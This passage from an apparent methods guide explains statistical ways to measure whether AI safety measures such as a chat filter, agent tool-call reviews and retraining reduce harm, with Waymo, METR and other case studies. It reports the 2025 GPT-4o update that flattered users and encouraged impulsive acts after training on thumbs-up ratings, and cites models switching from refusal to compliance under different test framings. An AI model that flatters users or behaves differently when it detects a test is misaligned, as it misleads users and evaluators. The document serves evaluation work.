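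The operator can detect smaller effects without waiting longer. Using a year of baseline data instead of four weeks lowers the minimum detectable effect from 40 to 29, if the service a year ago was similar enough to compare. The operator can also adjust for something that predicts the weekly count and that the filter cannot affect, such as the mix of countries users connect from. If such predictors explain half of the variance, the standard error falls by 29%, as much as it would if the study were twice as long.

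Bloom shows that splitting people 70/30 between treated and untreated groups, rather than evenly, raises the minimum detectable effect by only 9%. The evaluators of a large job-training experiment relied on this when staff wanted to turn away as few applicants as possible, and assigned two thirds of applicants to the programme. An operator reluctant to leave half its users unfiltered in a randomised test could likewise assign more than half of them to the filter.

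### How many events a study needs

For rare outcomes it is easier to work with the number of events than with weeks. Suppose two groups have the same amount of use, only one has the filter, and the counts follow the Poisson distribution. Let m be the expected number of harmful conversations in the unfiltered group and r the fraction that the filter removes. The expected difference between the groups is r × m. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two expected counts, m + (1 − r) × m, or (2 − r) × m. To have 80% power, the difference must equal 2.8 standard errors:

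r × m = 2.8 × √((2 − r) × m)

Squaring both sides and solving for m gives

m = 7.84 × (2 − r) / r²

The next table applies this formula to the chat service and to a rarer outcome that occurs twice a week, such as a conversation that leads to a report to the police.

| True fall | Events needed in the untreated group | Time per group at 100 a week, Poisson | Time per group at 100 a week, variance four times Poisson | Time per group at 2 a week, Poisson |
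|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 3 days | 2 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 20% | 353 | 3.5 weeks | 14 weeks | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 1,490 | 15 weeks | 60 weeks | 14 years |

The number of conversations doesn't appear in the formula. A service with 200 million conversations and 100 harmful ones learns no more about its filter than a service with 2 million and 100. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of events needed, because r is squared. Overdispersion multiplies the number by the ratio of the variance to the Poisson value, which is why the fourth column is four times the third. (It gives 14 weeks for a 20% fall, slightly less than the 16 in the earlier table, because here the variance falls along with the count.)

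The formula becomes unreliable when the counts are very small, but an exact calculation for a measure that eliminates the outcome gives almost the same answer, about 8 expected events. If an outcome has occurred three times in the service's history, comparing counts over a similar period is unlikely to show that a measure stopped it. The operator could instead count a more common event that tends to precede the severe one, but would have to assume that the filter affects both alike.

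### What zero events can show

Suppose the operator tests the filter on 60,000 ordinary conversations and finds no harmful response. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability is 5% when np is 3. The highest rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level is therefore

p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 60,000 conversations it gives 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is the rate the chat service had without the filter. The test therefore can't rule out, at that level, that the filter does nothing. The operator would need 120,000 conversations without a harmful response to show that the rate is at most half the old one.

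Clustering weakens the result further. Suppose the operator draws a random 3% of one week's users and reads all 60,000 of their conversations. If that week's harmful conversations come from only 50 users, as in the example above, the sample will include 1.5 of those users on average. Even without a filter, 22% of such samples would include none of them.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

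Gelman and Carlin (2014) explain in *Beyond Power Calculations* that in a weak study, only an overestimate of the effect can be significant. A significant result from such a study is therefore no more impressive for having been unlikely, and it can mislead an operator about the size of the effect.

The comparison with four weeks on each side has a standard error of about 14% of the baseline, so an estimated change is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 14%, or 27%. If the filter truly removes 10% of harmful conversations, any significant fall is at least 2.7 times the true one. The average factor by which significant results overstate the effect, which Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration ratio, is about 3.4 here. The study would have 11% power, and about 3% of its significant results would have the wrong sign, making a useful filter appear harmful.

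According to Gelman and Carlin, significant results from a study with 80% power overstate the true effect by only 12% on average. The exaggeration becomes troublesome when power drops below 50%, and wrong signs become common below 10%. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a p-value of 0.015. Other research on the sex of newborns mostly finds differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

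The exaggeration grows when companies publish selectively. If a company uses the four-week comparison to test twenty filters that each remove 10% of harmful conversations, about two will give a significant result. The company might then announce that those two filters each prevent about a third of harmful conversations, and drop the other eighteen, which work equally well.

A company can't detect the exaggeration by using its own estimate in a power calculation, because an inflated estimate makes the study look well powered. Gelman and Carlin therefore say the assumed effect must come from outside the study. For a filter, it could come from testing. If the filter catches 15% of known harmful responses in testing, the company should be suspicious of a measured 35% fall in harmful responses in live use.

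Lakens (2025) notes that Gelman now says he would not use the method in practice and sees its value as mainly rhetorical, although the 2014 article recommended the calculations both before and after data collection. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on a guess about the true effect, and when little is known about a new kind of filter, reasonable guesses can differ several-fold. The calculation is therefore most useful when repeated over a range of guesses. If every plausible effect is far below the minimum detectable effect, a significant result will exaggerate the true effect whichever guess is right.

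### Driverless cars as a worked case

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

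Even a car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed to detect a 20% improvement with 80% power: 11 billion miles for deaths, 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. These figures are on the low side, because the calculation uses a one-sided test and treats the human rate as exactly known. That rate also changes over time, and had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven only 1.3 million miles by the time of their study, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

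For injuries, this conclusion no longer holds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has far more cars than the 100 in the calculation, and its difference from human drivers is much larger than 20%. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reprints the company's account of two peer-reviewed studies accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One covers 127 million driverless miles and compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, at the same hours and on the same days of the week. In that study, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

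Matching by hour matters because Waymo drives about four times the average driver's share of miles overnight, when human crash rates are several times higher than usual. Of the 359 avoided crashes, 189 fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A benchmark that ignored the hour would make human drivers look safer than they would be on Waymo's schedule.

Waymo's website breaks down its crash results by severity for 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026, using methods from the company's earlier papers. It gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which imply the approximate counts below. The intervals treat the human crash rate as known and account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash count.

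| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain any of these three reductions. Even for serious crashes, the difference between Waymo's 3 and the roughly 58 expected from human drivers is large enough to rule it out. The human rate is less certain. Waymo raises the rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police, and its intervals don't include any error in that correction. Without the correction, the reduction would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

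Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo says that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. It is also unclear which human rate to use. According to the company's research, drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injuries, showing this with 80% power would take roughly 660 million miles. That is far less than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion because the assumed effect is four times as large.

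A percentage reduction needs a count beside it. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the probability of their having no serious crashes there would be less than 1 in 10,000. In Austin, human drivers would have had 3.6, and the probability is about 3%. In Atlanta, they would have had 1.9, and the probability is 15%.

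The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes that they judged, from written descriptions, too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. This left 64 crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where IIHS cautions that the sample was small. Confidence intervals don't account for errors in judging which crashes a person would have reported.

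All of these comparisons set the whole system against human drivers. It is much harder to tell whether one change made the system safer, because Waymo's cars are now in only 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. By the formula for equal groups, detecting the effect of a software update that halved this rate would take about 70 million miles before the update and another 70 million after. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so that would take about four months on each side. Detecting the effect of an update that prevented a fifth of injury crashes would take 527 million miles, or about two and a half years, on each side, with the software otherwise unchanged throughout.

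## Randomised comparisons in live systems

Before-and-after comparisons of the filter are imprecise mainly because the chat service varies so much from week to week. The operator can avoid comparing different weeks by tossing a coin for each user, switching the filter on for those who get heads, and counting harmful conversations in both groups over the same twelve weeks. Software companies call this an A/B test. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance run tens of thousands of these experiments daily to decide on features, prices and designs.

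### What the coin toss cancels

Suppose a new trick for evading the model's rules raises harmful conversations by 40% for a week. The unfiltered half of users have 70 instead of their usual 50. If the filter does nothing, the filtered half also have 70, and the difference is still zero. If the filter removes a fifth, the filtered half have 56, and the ratio of their count to the other half's is 0.8, as in an ordinary week. Holidays, news stories and slow trends cancel in the same way, including those that nobody at the company noticed. Assigning the filter by coin toss also prevents the confounding that would arise if cautious users chose it for themselves.

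Random assignment leaves chance as the only source of error in the comparison. Over twelve weeks, each half would have about 600 harmful conversations without the filter. If these are independent, the difference between the halves has a variance of 600 + 600 and a standard error of about 35. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error, or 97 conversations, which is 16% of 600. The before-and-after comparison, with twelve weeks on each side, included every user and took twice as long, but could not detect a fall smaller than 40%.

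The 16% figure depends on the large weekly swings coming from events that affect all users at once. If they come from a few users who each have several harmful conversations, random assignment doesn't cancel them, because all of a user's conversations fall in the same half. The variance is then four times as large, which doubles the minimum detectable effect to 32%. The operator can check which explanation is right by randomly splitting the users in its old logs and recording the weekly difference in harmful conversations between the halves. The standard deviation of that difference should be about 10 if harmful conversations are independent, and about 20 if a few users account for the swings.

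Even 32% is optimistic if the same users keep having harmful conversations throughout the trial. Suppose ten people have six each week for twelve weeks. Each person adds 72 harmful conversations to one side of the comparison, and the standard error rises to about 230. The operator should therefore also test the random split on twelve weeks of old data.

### What to randomise

The best unit to randomise depends on how far the measure's effects spread, and it need not be the individual user. For a chat filter, individual users are usually the best choice because there are many of them and each gets a consistent service.

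If the customers are companies or schools, colleagues share accounts and swap prompts, and an administrator may insist on one set of rules for everybody. The operator can randomise whole organisations instead of individual users, but the estimate will be less precise because members of an organisation resemble each other. If each organisation has m users and the correlation between colleagues is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 50 users per organisation and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is almost 2, so the trial needs about twice as many users for the same precision.

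Randomising by region suits a measure that changes what people tell one another, such as a public warning, or one that the law requires to be uniform within a territory. It also keeps most sharing of tricks within a region, since people mainly share them with others who speak their language. However, there are usually few regions. With ten in each group, a scandal in one large region can shift the whole result, and random assignment does not cancel the effect because the scandal affects only one group.

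Some measures can't be switched on for one user at a time. A new way of ordering the queue for human reviewers, for example, changes how long everybody waits. The operator can instead switch such a measure on for the whole service during randomly chosen time slots. The operator should pair similar slots, such as 2 to 3 p.m. on two successive Tuesdays, and toss a coin to decide which one gets the new ordering. Cases still waiting at 3 p.m. carry over and can affect results in the next slot, so the analyst should drop the first minutes of each slot or make the slots longer.

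The smallest unit to randomise is a single decision, such as whether to check one action by an AI agent. A few runs then provide many random assignments, and the results can show at which moments a check is worthwhile. But each decision affects later ones, which complicates the analysis.

### When blocked users come back

Suppose the filter stops 20 of the 50 weekly harmful conversations in its half, and ten of the people it stops open new accounts. The service assigns each new account to a half at random, so five of them get what they wanted without the filter. If the operator treats every account as a separate user, it counts 30 harmful conversations in the filtered half and 55 in the unfiltered half, a 45% reduction. If it traces the new accounts to their owners, the counts are 35 and 50, a 30% reduction. Neither figure matches the effect of a full launch, which would reduce the total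 from 100 to 60, or 40%, because new accounts would be filtered too.

Interference occurs when a safety measure affects people the trial counts as untreated. It can raise or lower harm among them. For example, if users with a safety filter stop finding tricks that work, they have fewer to pass on to users without it. Harm then falls in both groups, and the comparison understates the filter's effect.

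The operator can reduce account switching by assigning the filter per device or payment card. It can also test for interference by filtering 10% of users in some randomly chosen regions and 90% in others. If unfiltered accounts have harmful conversations more often in the 90% regions, blocked users are probably returning through those accounts.

When users blocked by a filter go to a competitor, the harm no longer appears in the operator's data. A trial inside one service can therefore estimate how much the filter reduces harm on that service, but not how much of that harm moves elsewhere.

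### Withholding a safety measure

A randomised trial leaves some people without a measure that the operator expects to protect them, and they usually haven't agreed to that. If the filter removes a fifth of harmful conversations, leaving half the users unfiltered for twelve weeks allows 120 harmful conversations that launching it to everyone immediately would have prevented.

A randomised trial leaves some people without the filter, and the usual defence is that nobody knows yet whether the filter helps. It might increase harm, or refuse people in distress who need an answer. If it does nothing, launching it for everyone protects no one and may stop the company from looking for something better. Delaying a launch or introducing a filter gradually also leaves people without it, and the company learns less than it would from a randomised trial.

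This reply is convincing when a filter has mixed test results, but weak when the harm is grave and there is already strong evidence that the filter works, as with one that reliably blocks working instructions for a weapon. In that case, the operator should give everyone the filter and randomise something less important, such as the wording of the refusal or the choice between two thresholds that both block the dangerous material.

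Between these extremes, the operator can make the unfiltered group smaller. The information from a week of the trial is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of users who have the filter. Withholding the filter from 5% of users instead of half lowers this product from 0.25 to 0.0475, which raises the minimum detectable effect after twelve weeks from 16% to 37%. Detecting a 16% effect would take 63 weeks. At one preventable harmful conversation a week, the longer trial would lead to 63 such conversations, about half as many as the twelve-week trial with an even split. A longer trial with a smaller unfiltered group therefore causes less harm for the same sensitivity, provided that the filter stays the same and the operator can wait.

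Zhang and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, which companies use for risky changes. The platform first selects a small group of eligible users, then randomises the change within that group. Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting the group adds randomness, and that an analyst who ignores this can get too many false positives.

If the operator has to introduce the filter in stages, it can measure the filter's effect by randomly choosing which users get it first. Suppose a quarter of users get the filter at the start, and the other three quarters get it after three, six and nine weeks respectively. Users still waiting serve as the comparison group for the first nine weeks. If events are independent, this schedule can detect a fall of about 20%. Random order withholds the filter from no more people than any other order would. If the operator starts with its paying customers instead,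 the groups differ from the outset, which makes it much harder to tell whether the filter caused a difference in outcomes.

### Using each user's past

Chance will sometimes put more of the troublesome users in one half of the trial. The operator can see some of this imbalance in data from before it began and correct for it. The standard method is CUPED ("controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data"), which Deng, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (2013).

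Let Y be a user's number of harmful conversations during the trial and X the same user's number before it. Bars denote group averages, with 1 for the filtered group and 0 for the unfiltered one. The adjusted estimate is

adjusted effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − θ × (X̄₁ − X̄₀)

θ = covariance of Y and X / variance of X

Here θ is the typical difference in Y for a one-unit difference in X. Random assignment makes X̄₁ and X̄₀ equal on average, so subtracting the second term reduces noise without biasing the estimate.

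With two groups of the same size, the operator can use totals instead of averages. Suppose the filtered users had 630 harmful conversations in the twelve weeks before the trial and the unfiltered users had 570. During the trial they have 540 and 600, a raw difference of −60. If θ, the weight on the pre-trial difference, is 0.5, the adjusted difference is −60 − 0.5 × 60, or −90. The raw comparison understates the filter's effect by a third because the filtered group had more harmful conversations to begin with.

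According to *Zero to Hero* (2021), adjusting an estimate reduces its variance by a proportion equal to the squared correlation between the estimate and the quantity used to adjust it. Deng and colleagues cut variance by about 50% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. The same reduction would lower the filter trial's minimum detectable effect from 32% to about 23%.

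CUPED may help much less with rare harms. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments have no earlier data or only data unrelated to the outcome. CUPED helps most when the same users cause harm month after month, which is also when the unadjusted trial is least precise. It helps little if abusive users keep opening new accounts, which have no history. Earlier warnings or refused requests may predict harm better than earlier harmful conversations, since more users have them.

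The adjustment can also make estimates worse. Zhang and colleagues report that at ByteDance, a common version that uses one θ for everybody more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. This can happen when the measure affects some users much more than others, and estimating θ separately in each trial group avoids it. Adjusting for something the filter can change, such as the number of messages sent during the trial, might also subtract part of the filter's effect.

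### Looking at the results early

An operator running a twelve-week trial will want to check the results every week, especially if the filter might be doing harm. But the usual 5% false-positive rate applies only to a single test at a time fixed in advance. If the filter does nothing and the operator tests every week, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the operator will wrongly report an effect about 20% of the time.

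*Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when users make decisions while continuously monitoring a test, and proposes p-values that stay valid whenever users stop the test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares ordinary and anytime-valid p-values in a simulated survey experiment with no real effects. Testing after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, severely inflated the false-positive rate of the ordinary p-values, while the rate for the anytime-valid p-values stayed below 5%.

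Many of these methods can be understood as betting. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the filter does nothing. If that claim is true, each harmful conversation is equally likely to come from either half. If the filter instead removes a fifth of the harmful conversations in its half, 5 in 9 of those that remain come from the unfiltered half. The operator therefore multiplies the stake by (5/9)/(1/2), or 1.11, for each harmful conversation in the unfiltered half, and by (4/9)/(1/2), or 0.89, for each one in the filtered half.

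If the filter does nothing, these gains and losses average out and the expected stake stays at 1. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the operator can check it after every conversation and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A stake with this property is called an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes to let an auditor choose test questions based on earlier answers and stop at any time.

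If the filter removes a fifth, the stake reaches 20 after five or six weeks on average. If it removes only 5%, the stake tends to shrink and may never reach 20, so it is safer to divide the stake among bets on several effect sizes. A separate bet that the filter increases harm can serve as an alarm. With two bets, each needs a threshold of 40 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe a service at Adobe that gives users confidence intervals they can monitor continuously. On any given date, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones. An operator who needs only a few planned looks can use intervals that are widened less. With four equally spaced looks, for example, the operator can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.018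 each time.

These guarantees still depend on assumptions about the data. If one user has six harmful conversations, the bet above counts six wins or six losses from one coin toss, so the operator should bet once per user. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a severe failure on real streams of forecasts, where detectors of this family raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. It recommends first running the deployed system on clean data and counting the alarms. The chat service could do this with its old logs and an imaginary filter.

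### Checking single actions of an AI agent

Sawarni and colleagues randomised single decisions, using a coin toss to decide whether each tool call went to review. One of their test environments, τ-bench Retail, simulates a shop's customer service. The agents ran on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed the calls and could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task correctly.

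The three effects require different amounts of modelling to estimate. Estimating the effect of one review while later reviews remain random only requires comparing runs after reviewed and unreviewed calls, because the probability of review is known. Adding a model that predicts the outcome reduces the noise, and errors in its predictions do not bias the estimate.

It is harder to estimate the effect of one review with none afterwards, or the gain from always reviewing one type of call. When a coin flip decides whether each tool call is reviewed, a run with ten calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having no reviews, so almost no run shows directly what happens without review. Sawarni and colleagues instead model how the effect of a review depends on the tool, earlier errors and other features of the run. To estimate each run's outcome under a different review policy, they subtract the estimated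 effect of each review the policy would have skipped and add the estimated effect of each missing review it would have required. The result is reliable only if the model of the effects is right.

They checked this by running nine review policies directly, 456 times each, and comparing the results with estimates from the 2,280 randomised runs with GPT-5 nano. All nine policies did better than never reviewing under both methods, and the direct result fell within the model's confidence interval for eight. For GPT-5 nano, reviews helped with both looking up information and changing records. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing lookups was close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details had a positive effect.

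The averages also hid differences between types of call in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised its score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls that turn a date into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). That result needs confirmation, because Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect anywhere, on average two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero. They recommend separate trials of the most promising reviews.

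The outcome in these two environments is task performance, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether review prevents harm. The analysis also assumes that reviews in one run don't affect another. That is reasonable for an automated reviewer, but human reviewers with more calls to check may give each one less attention.

### Carrying a result over to the next version

Companies update their models faster than they can run trials. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for using a trial of one version to estimate the effect of the next. The method applies to models that advise people, such as a system that suggests diagnoses to radiologists, and it gives a range for the effect instead of a single estimate.

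Imagine a model that tells the chat service's moderators which rule a conversation breaks. A trial of the old version recorded how well the moderators handled 1,000 cases, from 0 for badly to 1 for well, and experts later established the right answer for each. The operator runs the new version on the same cases and sorts them by whether the two versions agree:

| Cases | Average outcome with old version | Lowest possible with new version | Highest possible with new version |
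|---|---|---|---|
| 700 where both versions give the same advice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 where only the new version is right | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 where only the old version is right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The second and third rows rest on the assumption that correct advice never leads to a worse outcome than incorrect advice in the same case. The first row also depends on the two versions being equally reliable in cases of that kind. If moderators trust the new version more, they will follow it more often, which helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. The full method accounts for this with a further assumption. In the example, the new version is right in 100 more cases, but 0.73 lies inside the range, so the trial of the old version can't show whether the new one improves outcomes.

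Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on a real experiment with risk scores for bail decisions, where outcomes also lie between 0 and 1. For a new scoring model, the method estimated an average outcome between 0.62 and 0.74, and the true value was 0.73. An earlier method gave a range three times as wide (0.36 instead of 0.12). The old trial provides less information about new versions that differ more from the old one, so the new method's range widened to 0.33 for a version with a much lower threshold, which raised alerts for 80% of defendants instead of 28%.

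Trial data can contradict the method's assumptions. For example, if a trial compares two versions of a model and people do worse with the version that was right, then correct advice can sometimes do harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test does not prove that correct advice is always harmless. The method also requires that the model's output does not change the right answer. This is plausible for an X-ray but doubtful for a filter, because people trying to get past it change their requests once they learn what it blocks.

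### GPT-4o's successful A/B tests

A well-run trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

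OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests that the company ran with a small number of users before launching a new model. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem with its behaviour was clear, and the next day the company began restoring the old version.

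People probably did prefer the new model, at least at first, and there is no sign that randomisation failed. But none of the measures was designed to detect sycophancy. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so the model had learned to do well on one of the measures that OpenAI then used to judge it. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

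Measuring harm would not have been enough if the test was too small. A test on 1% of the chat service's users would include about one harmful conversation a week, so a doubling could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

### METR's missing tasks

People can also distort a trial by choosing what to include in it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. In the first trial, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

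METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published its latest figures, which suggest that AI now saves time. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of the developers surveyed, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others, a saving of 20%. If the developer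 holds back those four, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

If developers hold back some tasks before random assignment, the comparison is still fair for the tasks that remain, but dropping tasks after assignment can bias it. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they dropped the hardest ones, the average time without AI would look too short.

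METR is now changing the design of its trial. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would decline to take part and the trial would be less precise.

If a chat service asked business customers to volunteer for a randomised trial of its filter, those most worried about harmful responses would refuse to risk going without it. The trial would then measure the filter's effect on the customers who needed it least. Customers assigned to the filter might also leave because it annoys them. The operator should therefore record who declined to take part, and compare everyone it assigned to the filter with everyone it assigned to go without it, including those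 who later left.

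## Running the same inputs with and without the measure

An engineer can replay a stored request with and without the safety measure and see both outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), for that request. Medical researchers can't do this with a drug, because a patient who takes it can't also go through the same illness without it. Crossover trials, which give each patient two treatments in turn, come close, but the illness may have changed by the second treatment.

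Replaying the same inputs with and without the measure is faster than a live trial and exposes no user to the worse version. But it shows only what the system would have output next, not what the user would have done in response.

### How to run a replay

Replay is easiest with a measure like the chat service's filter, which acts on finished responses, because the operator can run it over old responses. If reviewers confirmed 100 harmful responses last week and the filter blocks 20 of them, it would have stopped 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 28%. The before-and-after plan needed 16 weeks on each side to detect an effect of that size. The operator must use responses that the engineers didn't use to build the filter, and should also run it on harmless responses to see how many it blocks by mistake.

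A measure that changes the model itself, such as retraining, requires new responses:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, each with everything that came before it.
2. Delete the original response and everything after it.
3. Generate a new response with the measure and another without it, using the same settings, tools and instructions.
4. Shuffle the responses, hide which version produced them, and have the same judge score them all.
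5. Compare the two verdicts on each prompt.

In the third step, the operator could generate half as many responses by comparing the new model's responses with the stored ones. This is risky, especially if the operator picked the prompts because they once drew a harmful response. Suppose 200 prompts each have a 50% chance of drawing a harmful response. The operator collects the 100 that did so last month and runs them through the same model again. Only about 50 responses will be harmful, an apparent 50% reduction even though no measure was added. This is regression to the mean, and generating new responses from both versions avoids it.

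The responses without the measure also show how much harm there was to prevent. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that AI companies should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. A model may give few dangerous answers because it reliably refuses dangerous requests or because it doesn't know the answers. If it doesn't know them, the same safeguards might fail on a more knowledgeable successor.

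Bowen and colleagues' case study covers four models from 2024. GPT-4o and o1 scored highest on chemistry, answering 70–75% of test questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, but they scored lower on chemistry. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards and used harmless chemistry questions as a proxy, so they couldn't measure how much the safeguards reduced compliance. A company that has both versions of a model can measure this reduction.

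### The paired test

Suppose the operator retrains its model to be safer and runs 2,000 difficult prompts through the old and new versions. Harmful responses fall from 200 to 140:

| | Harmless with new model | Harmful with new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful with old model | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless with old model | 1,740 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,860 | 140 | 2,000 |

On 1,820 prompts the verdict is the same for both models, so these prompts don't favour either one. The other 180 consist of 120 that improved and 60 that worsened. If the two models were equally safe, each of the 180 would be as likely to improve as to worsen, like a coin toss. The difference between the two numbers would then have a standard deviation of √180, or 13.4. The actual difference is 60, so

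z = (120 − 60) / √(120 + 60) = 4.5

This is McNemar's test. A z of 4.5 means the result is 4.5 standard errors from zero. Two equally safe models would differ this much by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons.

An analyst who ignored the pairing would treat the results as coming from two separate sets of 2,000 prompts. The standard error would be 17.6 instead of 13.4, and z would be 3.4 instead of 4.5. Without pairing, the operator would need about 3,450 prompts per model to reach a z of 4.5.

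Pairing helps here because the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only 14 prompts (2,000 × 10% × 7%) instead of 80. The verdict would then change on 312 prompts, and the paired test would give a z of 3.4, the same as the unpaired test.

The test assumes the prompts are independent. If the 2,000 prompts are 100 requests with 20 phrasings each, the operator should work out the net change for each request and analyse those 100 numbers instead.

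Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different verdicts on the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. The new model may therefore be no worse on many of the 60 prompts that worsened. The paired test allows for this, since random changes go both ways and increase the standard error. The operator can reduce the noise by generating several responses per prompt and comparing the share that are harmful.

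A control can show how much difference the test procedure produces by itself. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares responses to the same prompts under two framings. Models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as they switched the other way. In a control with harmless prompts, the measured effect was close to zero (0.0014 on average), so faults in the procedure probably didn't cause the imbalance.

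The 30% drop in harm was measured on the 2,000 difficult prompts, and the drop in live use could be different. To estimate the drop in live use, the operator would have to replay a random sample of ordinary conversations. Only 1 in 20,000 of these is harmful at the chat service, so a random sample of 2,000 would probably contain no harmful conversations.

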